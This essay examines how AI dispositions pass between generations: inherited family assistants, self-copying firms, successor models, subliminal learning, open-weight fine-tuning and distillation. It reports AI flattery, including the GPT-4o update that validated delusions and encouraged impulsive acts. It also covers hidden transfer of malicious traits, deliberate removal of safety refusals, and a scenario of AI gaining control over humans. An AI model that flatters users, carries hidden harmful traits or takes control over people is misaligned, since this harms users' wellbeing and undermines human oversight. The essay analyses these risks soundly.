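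When people reproduce and a dominant AI system doesn't, natural selection acts on the people. If those who got on well with the AI had more children, later generations would suit it better, but this process would do nothing to make the AI suit them. Human success would depend on the AI, which is the opposite of the dependence that might make AI helpful. AI passed from parents to children is more promising in this respect, because each family's version could spread or die out with the family.

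### How much of an assistant a child could inherit

Most of an assistant is the same for all families who use the same product, because these families share its weights and the strengths and weaknesses that come from them. Selection among families can act only on what differs between them, so it cannot act on these shared traits.

| Part of the assistant | Who shapes it | Does it differ between families? | Could a child inherit it? |
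|---|---|---|---|
| The main model's weights | The developer | Not among users of the same product | Only if the family keeps its own copy |
| Small add-ons to the weights | Whoever trains them | It could | While the main model they fit remains in use |
| Memories and instructions | Mostly the user | Yes | As text, if the provider and the law allow it |

Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* explains how app developers could teach new skills to the language model on Apple's devices. The training left the main model's weights unchanged and adjusted a small add-on set, called an adapter, of about 160 megabytes. Each adapter worked only with a particular version of the main model, so developers had to retrain it when the model changed. In a thread on Apple's forum titled *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer asked whether there would be a version for the company's next operating systems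 and was told that Apple no longer supported adapters.

Those adapters belonged to app developers, but a family's adapter would have the same weakness. A mother might train one for ten years, and an update could then make it useless before her daughter was old enough to want it. In an essay for *Max Planck Research*, Rainey (2023) accepts that devices and operating systems will change rapidly, and argues that parents need only pass on the state of the algorithms that have learned to respond to them. But learned weights are hard to separate from the model they were trained with. The family could save the examples it used and train a new adapter on them, if the new system allowed adapters.

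Text is much easier to move. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes how a user asks one assistant for a summary of what it has stored about them, then pastes it into the other. Sanglaji (2026) announced in *Make the switch* that Google offers something similar for its Gemini assistant and also lets people bring their chat history. A parent's notes could therefore last longer than the product that collected them, and a child could use them with another company's assistant.

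The notes would carry over facts about the family more reliably than they would the old assistant's dispositions. A new model that reads "Dad is allergic to penicillin" can use the fact as well as the old one did. But if the old model was patient with bad news, that patience came largely from its weights, and the new model may not share it. Some dispositions could survive as instructions, though. For example, an instruction to always be encouraging might lead successive models to flatter the family.

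The text that a child could inherit from a parent's AI assistant would take up very little space. Notes as long as a 100,000-word book would take up about 0.6 megabytes, less than half a percent of the size of one of Apple's adapters, which was itself a small addition to a model. Size is a poor measure of influence, since a note that a user is pregnant could change much of an assistant's advice. Even so, the developer would determine most of what makes an assistant honest or manipulative.

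The OECD notes that the law is uneven or silent on many questions about inheriting AI systems, and that access to a dead person's conversations with an assistant depends on the platform's terms and local succession rules. These conversations may also contain other people's secrets, so a parent might have good reasons not to pass them on.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* estimates that 25 to 120 cycles of AI training and deployment fit into one human generation. Anything a child could inherit would have to survive all of them. Suppose a family's particular way of using AI has a 95% chance of surviving each cycle, allowing for updates, lost accounts and changes of mind. Its chance of survival is about 28% over 25 cycles and about 0.2% over 120. To match the 95% inheritance of *Wolbachia* in fruit flies, it would need a chance of surviving each cycle of about 99.8% if there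 were 25 cycles, or 99.96% if there were 120.

Under the condition given earlier, a purely inherited symbiont spreads only if w/u exceeds 1/v. With v at 0.28, families with the trait would need about 3.6 times as many children as other families for it to spread by inheritance alone, and no plausible assistant would give them that large an advantage.

### What selection on families would favour

Even if a law solved all these problems and every child received a perfect copy, an AI trait that gave families 5% more children would need about 94 generations, or more than 2,300 years, to spread from 1% of families to half of them. Developers would change the main model thousands of times in that period. A company that noticed the trait could give it to every customer in the next update.

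Selection might favour the wrong traits anyway. Inheritance favours whatever raises v·w, and where nearly all children survive, w depends mainly on how many children people have. An assistant that persuaded its users to skip university and marry early could have a higher v·w than one that made them healthier or happier.

An assistant could spread just as well by raising v, the share of children who keep the family's assistant. If half of all children kept it and a new version raised that share to 60%, the new version would gain as much as if it had led families to have 20% more children. It might persuade more children to keep it by being good company, or by making them afraid to manage without it. Inheritance ties an AI's spread to how many children a family has, but families also want many other things.

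Rainey suggests that inheriting AI from one parent would work best, because mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, normally come from one parent. If they came from both, conflicts between them could harm the offspring, and harmful mutations could spread. But if only mothers passed on an assistant, helping their sons would not help it spread through inheritance. If both parents passed it on, helping sons would help it spread, but it could also enter new family lines with each marriage, which can allow even a harmful symbiont to spread.

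Rainey worries that governments, parties or churches could interfere with selection by altering what parents pass on to serve the group's own goals. In the magazine essay, Rainey imagines religious groups and political parties telling followers to use only approved AI systems. A law that made everyone copy the family AI would make it easier for such groups to interfere. Parents would still pass the AI to their children, but its content would reflect what the group wanted.

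### Firms that have offspring

Firms can avoid the problem of slow generations. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce in a way that lets selection build on the results. A successful firm may grow, or a few employees may leave to start a rival, but the rival needn't work the same way. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, attributes this to the cost of training people and transferring an organisation's structure.

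AI agents could make it much cheaper to copy a firm's structure and knowledge. Schönfeldt describes firms in which people and AI agents work as colleagues and the agents learn how the business runs. To found another firm, the owners copy the agents, which carry the organisation's structure and knowledge, and hire new people where needed. In a 2026 paper, Rainey, who thanks Schönfeldt for ideas about businesses, adds that the copied AI could hold the old firm's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions. Schönfeldt's analysis is theoretical and preliminary, so it doesn't show how well such copies would work.

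If the firm is the host, copying its AI into a daughter firm is vertical transmission, and selling it to an unrelated company is horizontal transmission. The two could be hard to separate in practice, because a daughter firm might also buy software from outside and hire people who bring habits from competitors. Many firms would probably rent the same few models, so the inherited differences between firms would be mainly in their instructions, records and procedures.

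Selection could act quickly even on those differences. Suppose each firm of one kind founds a daughter firm every two years, each firm of another kind founds one every three years, and none of them closes. If there is one firm of each kind at the start, there would be 64 of the first kind and 16 of the second after 12 years, which is less than half a human generation.

A firm needs enough resources to found another, so the AI's copying would depend closely on the firm's success. It is less certain that people would benefit. Customers can take their money elsewhere, which gives the firm a reason to serve them, at least in ways they notice. Workers are in a weaker position if the AI holds most of the firm's knowledge, because they are easier to replace. Rainey thinks such firms would probably select, train and keep people according to how well they followed the AI's routines. A warehouse system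 that wore out its staff could spread from firm to firm if it cut costs enough to pay for new warehouses and replacement workers.

### Who governs the pair

Rainey and Hochberg warn that even if an AI could reproduce only when its humans did, it might still end up controlling them. They base this warning on the origin of the complex cell, which formed when two microbes merged. One was an archaeon, a single-celled organism distinct from bacteria, and it gave rise to the nucleus, which controls much of what the cell does. The other was a bacterium whose descendants became the mitochondria, which still have a little DNA of their own but lost most of their genes and came under the control of the nucleus.

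The bacterium that became mitochondria did very well by the usual evolutionary measure. Its descendants live in nearly all animal, plant and fungal cells and reproduce when those cells do. Few partners have reproductive interests so closely aligned, yet the partnership is very unequal. In the arrangement that Rainey and Hochberg imagine, humans would be in the mitochondria's position, supplying reproduction and energy while AI served as the information centre.

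Having made the AI would not protect us. Rainey's 2026 paper argues that selection on the human-AI pair would not depend on where its parts came from, and would favour control by whichever part was better at coordinating the whole. In the magazine essay, Rainey writes that selection would favour traits useful to the pair "irrespective of negative consequences for the lower-level units", which here include people.

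Hochberg is calmer about the prospect. He says in the statement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that it would not necessarily be threatening, since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But a stable organisation can still be bad for its members. Bacteria presumably didn't mind losing their independence, but a person might mind very much, even if they were well fed and had many descendants.

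Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that cooperation and reliance on information from AI don't settle whether a new centre of control has emerged. A driver who would be lost without a navigation system still decides where to go, so the system remains an external aid. Shi thinks today's AI mostly supports human thinking in this way, and recommends designs that let people reject, reinterpret or delete what the AI has stored.

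The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer the process and keep their agency. To do so with an inherited assistant, a child would need the right to refuse it. But Rainey's law is meant to tie the assistant's spread to the family's reproduction, and each refusal weakens that link. If the law allowed no refusals, families could not drop a harmful assistant and would have to wait many generations for selection to remove it.

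## Successor models trained or distilled by the same developer

Generations of AI models can be much shorter than human generations. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, retired it from ChatGPT the following March. New models usually draw heavily on the developer's old ones, and a disposition can pass from one to the next in four main ways. The developer can continue training the old weights, train the new model on the old one's answers, have the old model grade the new one's answers, or reuse the same training recipe.

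### Copying a disposition and recreating it

A route copies a disposition if the successor has it because the predecessor did, and recreates it if the same cause acts separately on each model, so that the successor would have the disposition even if the predecessor had never existed.

| Route | What the successor gets | Copied or recreated? |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training | The old weights, then altered | Copied, unless the new training removes it |
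| Training on old answers | A sample of the old model's behaviour | Copied, if the sample carries it |
| Old model as grader | Scores for the successor's own answers | Copied if the scores reflect the grader's own leanings, recreated if they follow the developer's instructions |
| Reused recipe | The same data, raters or reward settings | Recreated |

How a model came to flatter users affects how a developer can keep its successors from doing the same. If flattery passes only by copying, deleting the flattering model and all its answers will end it. But if it comes from human raters who like flattery, they will reward it in the next model too.

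Continued training can preserve old behaviour well. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) trained small language models over six generations. Each child started from its parent's adapter, a small add-on to the main weights, and learned one new skill from 300 examples, mixed with 150 examples of older skills. In lineages that didn't have to merge with others, accuracy on the first skill rose from 0.85 to 0.88 by the end. Without the older examples, the new training might have overwritten that skill.

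Developers routinely use answers and scores from existing models to train new ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company fine-tunes a pre-trained model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

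A harmless habit that spread through OpenAI's models shows how these routes can combine. After GPT-5.1 launched, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward signal meant to encourage the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the signal tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy responses were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest.

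The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where it had been rewarded. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5 probably picked up the habit from these reused answers. The reward may also have recreated it, since GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

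### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Mentions of goblins are easy to filter out of data because anyone can search for the word. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows their design. The researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love cats. They have it continue sequences of numbers and discard any output that refers to cats. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the instruction about cats. They ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, and count how often it answers "cat".

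A student model sometimes acquires its teacher's preference from numbers the teacher generated alone. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open-weight model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

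The steering-vector study offers an explanation that fits this condition. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in roughly one direction, much like adding the same list of numbers to it at every step. The student learns to produce similar number sequences by acquiring a similar shift. If the student started from the same weights as the teacher, that shift also affects what it says about cats. In a model with unrelated weights, the same shift would probably have a different effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises other work finding that the signal is concentrated at a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different continuations. Excluding those positions from training removes most of the transfer.

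Inheritance of this kind is often inexact. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that a student's preference often shifted towards a colour related to its teacher's favourite, sometimes more than towards the favourite itself. The traits can also be harmful. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies the effect with teachers instructed to give malicious responses, again using only number sequences as training data.

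It is unclear how far the results apply to commercial models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only an adapter, so a developer that retrains all the weights of a large model might see much less of it. The GPT experiments can't easily settle this, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service. A shared base model may also not be strictly necessary, since the text-optimisation study cites 2026 work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions.

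A judge model can pass on a trait even if the student never sees anything the judge has written. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had two small models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's base model that the researchers had made to prefer one animal, for instance by telling it that it loved elephants. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. The student wrote eight lists for each prompt, and training made the higher-scoring lists more likely. A matching student trained under a judge that preferred a different animal.

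After 80 updates, students shifted towards their own judge's animal in 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of text and pair of animals. The judges slightly favoured syllables that shared letters with their animal's name, or numbers of a certain size. When Kim and Choi removed only the difference between the two judges' scores in two combinations, the transfer disappeared.

The effects were small, with a typical shift changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. The animals that students named in their answers changed in only two combinations, which could be chance given the number of tests. Judges from a different model family produced no detectable transfer, and neither did larger judges, including those from the student's own family. When the judges preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, students' preferences shifted at some point in 7 of 12 combinations,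 and their answers changed in 4 of those. Some shifts went against the judge's preference.

Hidden inheritance is therefore most likely within one company, where old and new models often share a base. It should weaken when the company pre-trains a new base from scratch. A habit visible in the old model's answers can still pass to a model built on the new base, because that model can imitate it.

### How chance removes rare behaviours

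When a developer trains a model on its predecessor's answers, the sample of answers may miss rare behaviours. Suppose the predecessor does something odd in 1 of every 1,000 answers, and the developer trains the successor on 2,000 answers chosen at random. The chance that none of them contains the odd behaviour is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.14.

The successor won't necessarily learn a behaviour just because it appears in the data. The sample would contain two examples on average, which may be far too few. Gilestro cites a finding that about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. That number stayed about the same even though the largest models trained on some 20 times as much other text as the smallest, so the number of examples mattered more than their share of the data.

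If each successor shows the behaviour exactly as often as it appeared in its training sample, and each later model trains on 2,000 answers from the one before, the behaviour has about a 54% probability of disappearing by chance alone within five generations, and about 71% within ten.

Biologists call such changes genetic drift. Gilestro shows that a simple model of repeated retraining is mathematically equivalent to the Wright–Fisher process, the standard description of drift, in which each generation is a random sample of the last. Diversity, the chance that two randomly drawn items differ, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation, where n is the sample size. With 200 samples, it takes about 139 generations to halve. Rare behaviours can disappear long before the model's overall behaviour looks less varied.

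Real networks copy their samples inexactly. Some assign probability to things absent from their training data, which slows the loss of variety, while others concentrate on what is already common, which speeds it up. Gilestro trained an image-generating network on 30 kinds of handwritten digit, then trained each new copy only on images generated by the previous one. Within 15 generations, the network produced only one kind. When about 10% of the training images in each generation were real, all 30 kinds survived.

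In the simple model, a little fresh data prevents most of the loss. One real example per generation preserves two-thirds of the original diversity, and ten preserve 95%, no matter how many machine-made examples accompany them. But fresh human data can replenish only what people write, so it will dilute a quirk that began in a machine and is rare in human writing.

Drift is also as likely to remove a rare good habit, such as warning users about dangerous drug combinations, as an equally rare bad one, such as insulting them. A habit that lasts for many generations of models has probably been favoured by selection. Suppose whoever selects the training answers is twice as likely to keep one if it flatters the user. If flattery starts at 1 answer in 1,000 and isn't lost early, it will pass 1 in 10 after about seven generations.

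### Whose descendant is the successor?

A successor can pick up a trait, such as flattery, from an older model's weights or answers. This transmission is vertical if we treat the model as the host and horizontal if we treat users as the hosts. A model can also pick up traits from a model that grades it during training. The grader needn't be an ancestor, so if the model behind one product grades the model behind another, any trait that passes between them passes horizontally, even when we treat the model as the host. A reused training recipe belongs to the developer and doesn't pass through a model at all.

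Whether successor training favours dispositions that benefit people depends on what makes a developer carry a disposition into the next model.

### From users' welfare to the next model

A large developer with enough money will almost certainly train another model, whatever users think of the current one. It mostly decides which dispositions to keep. OpenAI said in 2025 that it tests a candidate model on skills such as maths and coding, checks it for safety, and has experienced staff try it out. The company then gives the model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and how much people use it.

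Regulation could give a developer a reason to drop a popular and profitable model, and it can also affect the timing. OpenAI promises software developers at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster.

Users' welfare can affect the next model through the market only if users who are better off notice it and pay or come back because of it. Enough users have to do so for the developer to see the pattern, and the developer has to connect it with the right disposition in the model.

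A chatbot can harm many more users than its developer loses. Suppose its flattery leads one user in 20 into a serious mistake. Half of them realise it, half of those blame the chatbot, and half of those cancel their subscriptions. The developer loses about 0.6% of its users (1/20 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2). If the same flattery persuades another 1% of users not to leave, the developer ends up with more users than it would have had without the flattery.

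*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that users may not notice the harm from flattery. For 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, answers from 11 leading models contradicted that judgment in 51% of cases on average. In an experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering chatbot or a more candid one. Those who got flattery rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

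The experiment measured what people intended to do after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict, so it doesn't show that anyone lost a friend or that flattery increases subscriptions. But a developer who looked only at the ratings would have chosen the flattering model.

Usage is also a doubtful measure of benefit. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, describes research in which OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may turn to chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. Either way, a company that aims for more use can't assume it is making people better off.

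### The case for markets and developer review

People who trust the market also have good evidence, since much of what people ask of AI is easy to check. If a program doesn't run or a spreadsheet doesn't add up, the customer finds out quickly and can try a competitor. For work like this, developers' revenue should closely track how much users benefit.

Some theory also supports this view. Dalla Riva shows that, if model lineages inherit, vary and compete, selection favours models that distinguish between situations when their tasks do. Post-training can also restore distinctions that ordinary text supports only weakly. If a developer's tests separate good medical advice from bad, competition should produce models that can tell them apart. But a model faces no penalty for merging situations that no task distinguishes. For example, users may well give the same thumbs-up whether they are better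 off or merely feel better.

Developers can look for such differences deliberately, without waiting for flattering models to lose customers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that OpenAI described GPT-5 as less sycophantic than its predecessors. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the MIT laboratory found that the newer model handled simulated mental health crises significantly better, though it still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly.

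### GPT-4o

The history of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, provides some support for both sides. In late April 2025 the company released an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI said several changes had combined to weaken the reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

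The update did well in OpenAI's formal tests, and users in the small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and later said this was "the wrong call". OpenAI says its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. The article also says that the version won its trials because users came back more often, and that managers put engagement first.

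OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. That was impressively quick, and the company promised to let behaviour problems block future launches even when user trials looked good. But its process had allowed the release of a model with a harmful tendency to flatter because users liked it. OpenAI reversed the decision because of a public backlash and its own monitoring, and people are less likely to protest if flattery increases slowly.

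In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and simultaneously removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, reported that users protested and that, within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return for paying customers and the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked the reversal to lost subscriptions.

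GPT-4o may have gotten its reprieve both because it benefited people and because they were attached to it. OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons: some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. In a post that ASCII.jp reproduced, Altman said the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways".

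Attachment can't be separated neatly from benefit. One user wrote, in a Reddit post quoted by Platformer, that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, and it may well have. Altman distinguished between users who get good advice and users who think they feel better while a chatbot nudges them away from their longer-term well-being, as Salon (2025) reported. How often people use the model doesn't distinguish these two groups. Attachment and the trouble of switching explain GPT-4o's reprieve at least as well as benefit does, because OpenAI responded to what paying customers wanted and offered no evidence that GPT-4o left them better off than GPT-5 would have.

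The reprieve lasted about six months, until OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates its popularity among the paying users who could choose it. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. Still, most people had moved to a newer model, which is consistent with finding it more useful, but it was also the default.

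OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to software developers after removing it from ChatGPT, and scheduled the last general-purpose versions in its API to shut down 11 months later, on 14 January 2027. Versions that customers fine-tuned will shut down at the same time as the model they came from. Businesses may have kept using GPT-4o because it worked well for them, or because replacing it meant rewriting and retesting their software.

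Part of GPT-4o's character survived its removal from ChatGPT. OpenAI says that user feedback on the model "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave people more control over warmth and enthusiasm. The company attributes this to user requests and doesn't mention training on GPT-4o's answers, so the disposition seems to have been recreated because users asked for it. Warmth differs from flattery, since a friendly adviser can still tell someone that they are wrong. But users' ratings may reward both, so a developer who wants to recreate only the warmth needs a test that can distinguish them.

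Some users don't accept a recreation. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a campaign still trying to save GPT-4o eight months after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. In October 2026, one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, without the training data or methods. People could then keep running GPT-4o regardless of what OpenAI decided about its successors.

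## Copied weights, open release, and fine-tuning or distillation by others

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it controlled the weights. Like other large developers, it ran many copies of the model at once and added or removed them as demand changed. If the firm is the host, loading the weights onto another thousand machines is growth within one host, like bacteria multiplying inside a single fly. If users are the hosts, the new machines spread the model horizontally only when they serve new customers, not when they give existing customers faster answers.

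While one company controls all the copies, it can replace them with a single decision, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. The copies are also identical, so there is no variation for selection to act on. Once the weights leave the company, other people can change them and decide whether to keep running them.

### Copies that leave the developer

A developer that licenses its weights to another firm can keep some control through the contract, for instance by requiring the firm to install updates. The developer has no contract with someone who steals the weights, though a thief may keep the copy private to avoid getting caught. With open release, anyone can download the weights, and the developer can't recall the copies.

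A current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of an earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, with substantially more computing power used for post-training. Moonshot began selling access in October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that the weights were on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models.

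K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Few people could run it at home, so most will use it through a company that has the hardware. By 27 July, ten days after K3's launch, Willison (2026) found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Most charged the same as Moonshot. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million in any 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or its derivatives commercially.

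Open release is close to horizontal transmission if the hosts are firms or people. A bank in Lagos and a game studio in Seoul can download the same weights without any connection to each other, and both could keep running them if the developer, Moonshot, went bankrupt. If the model ruined the game studio, the bank's copy would still work, and so would the file on Hugging Face that the next adopter downloads. News of the studio's ruin might deter other adopters, but only if someone worked out that the model caused it and told them.

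### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps how published models descend from one another. It uses records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where people who upload a modified model can name the one they started from. These links form family trees. A child model may be a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge of several models, or a quantization, a copy whose weights are stored less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines.

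One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 children, 13 of them quantizations and five fine-tunes. Only two, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. This seems to be typical, since Laufer and colleagues say quantizations and adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to have descendants.

Some lineages reach nearly 40 generations, but many trees are wide and shallow because most people start directly from a well-known base model. A disposition in a popular base model can therefore reach many adopters in one step, whereas one that first appears in a fine-tune usually spreads less, because few models are built on that fine-tune.

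To see which traits persist, the researchers compared the short descriptions that Hugging Face stores for each model, including its licence, languages and task. Models in the same tree had more similar descriptions than models picked at random. Across about 320,000 parent-child links, the licence stayed the same in 85%, and the task in about 77% of the links where it could be compared. If licences changed at the same rate in every generation, about 44% would last five generations unchanged.

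Siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which would be odd if the changes were random. If a random tenth of the traits changed in each child, a child would match its parent on 90% of traits, but two siblings would match on only about 81%, because both have changed. For siblings to be more alike than parent and child, different people must be making the same changes.

Fine-tunes usually list fewer languages than their parents, and the list shifts strongly towards English. Licences tend to get looser, and 84% of licence changes fit a single ordering that runs broadly from commercial and restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the agreement. People who fine-tune Gemma models most often replace it with the Apache or MIT licence, which contain no such terms,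 even though this may break the original agreement. So rules meant to protect third parties can disappear within one generation without anyone changing the model's behaviour.

Derived models also tend to have less documentation. On average, a parent's model card, which explains what the model does and what its risks are, is about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Someone choosing among the grandchildren of a famous model may have little information about them.

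Some of the resemblance between siblings could arise because fine-tuning software fills in many of the same entries. Laufer and colleagues warn that changes to Hugging Face's forms affect what people report. Their analysis also misses any descent that nobody recorded. A bigger problem for studying dispositions is that the descriptions don't record behaviour. A fine-tune could have the same licence, language and task as its parent, yet help with requests that the parent would refuse.

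### What fine-tuning keeps and removes

If the model is the host, fine-tuning is vertical transmission with alteration. The child starts with all its parent's dispositions. The new training then strengthens those its examples exercise and may overwrite those they contradict. Its effect on other dispositions is harder to predict. Skills such as writing grammatical sentences will probably survive, because almost any text exercises them, but rarer behaviour is more likely to change.

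In one of Gilestro's simulations, a learner passed on 1,000 items of knowledge, divided into ten topics, and received a fixed number of fresh real examples each generation. About half of a topic's rare items survived when all the examples covered that topic, compared with 7% when the same number of examples covered all ten topics. The learner was a simple statistical model that lost whatever it didn't sample, so real networks will give different figures. But the result suggests that a hospital that wants its fine-tuned model to keep refusing to help with poisonings should include examples of such refusals in its training data, rather than rely on general conversation to preserve them.

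*Beyond the Binary* pointed out that adopters can also remove safety training deliberately. This is easier than teaching a model something new, because a model trained to refuse questions about explosives usually still has whatever chemistry it learned in pre-training, and an adopter only needs to train it to answer. Whether refusals survive in an open model's descendants therefore depends a good deal on who adopts it, since a bank would probably want to keep them but a fraudster wouldn't.

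Leaving knowledge out of a model's training data should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because adopters have to supply the missing knowledge themselves. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That reduction was small. The previous model had scored 33%, so adopters still received a model that was much better at hacking than its predecessor.

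A hidden disposition is less likely than refusals to be removed deliberately, because nobody trains against a disposition they haven't noticed, but it could still fade by accident. If the parent model's developer later finds and fixes it, the fix won't reach models that other people have already made. For example, anyone who fine-tuned K3 in August has a sibling of K3.1 Pro, and gets none of Moonshot's later corrections unless they start again from the new weights or merge those weights with their own.

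### Merging models

Merging combines the weights of two or more trained models, often by averaging them. Laufer and colleagues found merging much rarer than the other ways of making a new model. Gilestro calls it mainstream and counts thousands of hybrids, some of which have topped leaderboards. They can both be right, because thousands is a small share of the more than three million models that Hugging Face hosted by 2026.

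Merging can combine skills from separate lineages. Gilestro merged language models with different specialisms, and the merged model outperformed every parent. Keeping each parent's strongest contribution worked better than plain averaging, which can dilute each parent's best skills. Merging failed altogether when the lineages had learned conflicting conventions, but not when they had only drifted apart.

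Merging two models can carry a disposition from one parent into the other parent's family line, like a symbiont that fathers pass on as well as mothers. If someone merges a good programming model with a good medical one, the result might inherit the programming model's tendency to flatter along with its skill.

Merging might also restore what fine-tuning has removed. In every run of Gilestro's six-generation population of language models, merging a model with its own stored ancestor worked better than merging it with a contemporary. With open weights, the ancestor usually remains available to anyone who kept a copy. However, Gilestro measured skills, and a lost tendency to refuse requests might not come back as readily.

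### Distillation by a rival

A rival can copy some of a model's behaviour without its weights by training on its answers, sometimes with the developer's permission. DeepSeek used data from its R1 model to train smaller models built on Qwen and Llama, which came from other developers, and R1's terms allow outsiders to do the same. A disposition that passes to a model with its own lineage has passed horizontally, whether we treat models or firms as the hosts.

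In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, and said details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Moonshot allegedly targeted Claude's skills in coding, data analysis and using computers, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

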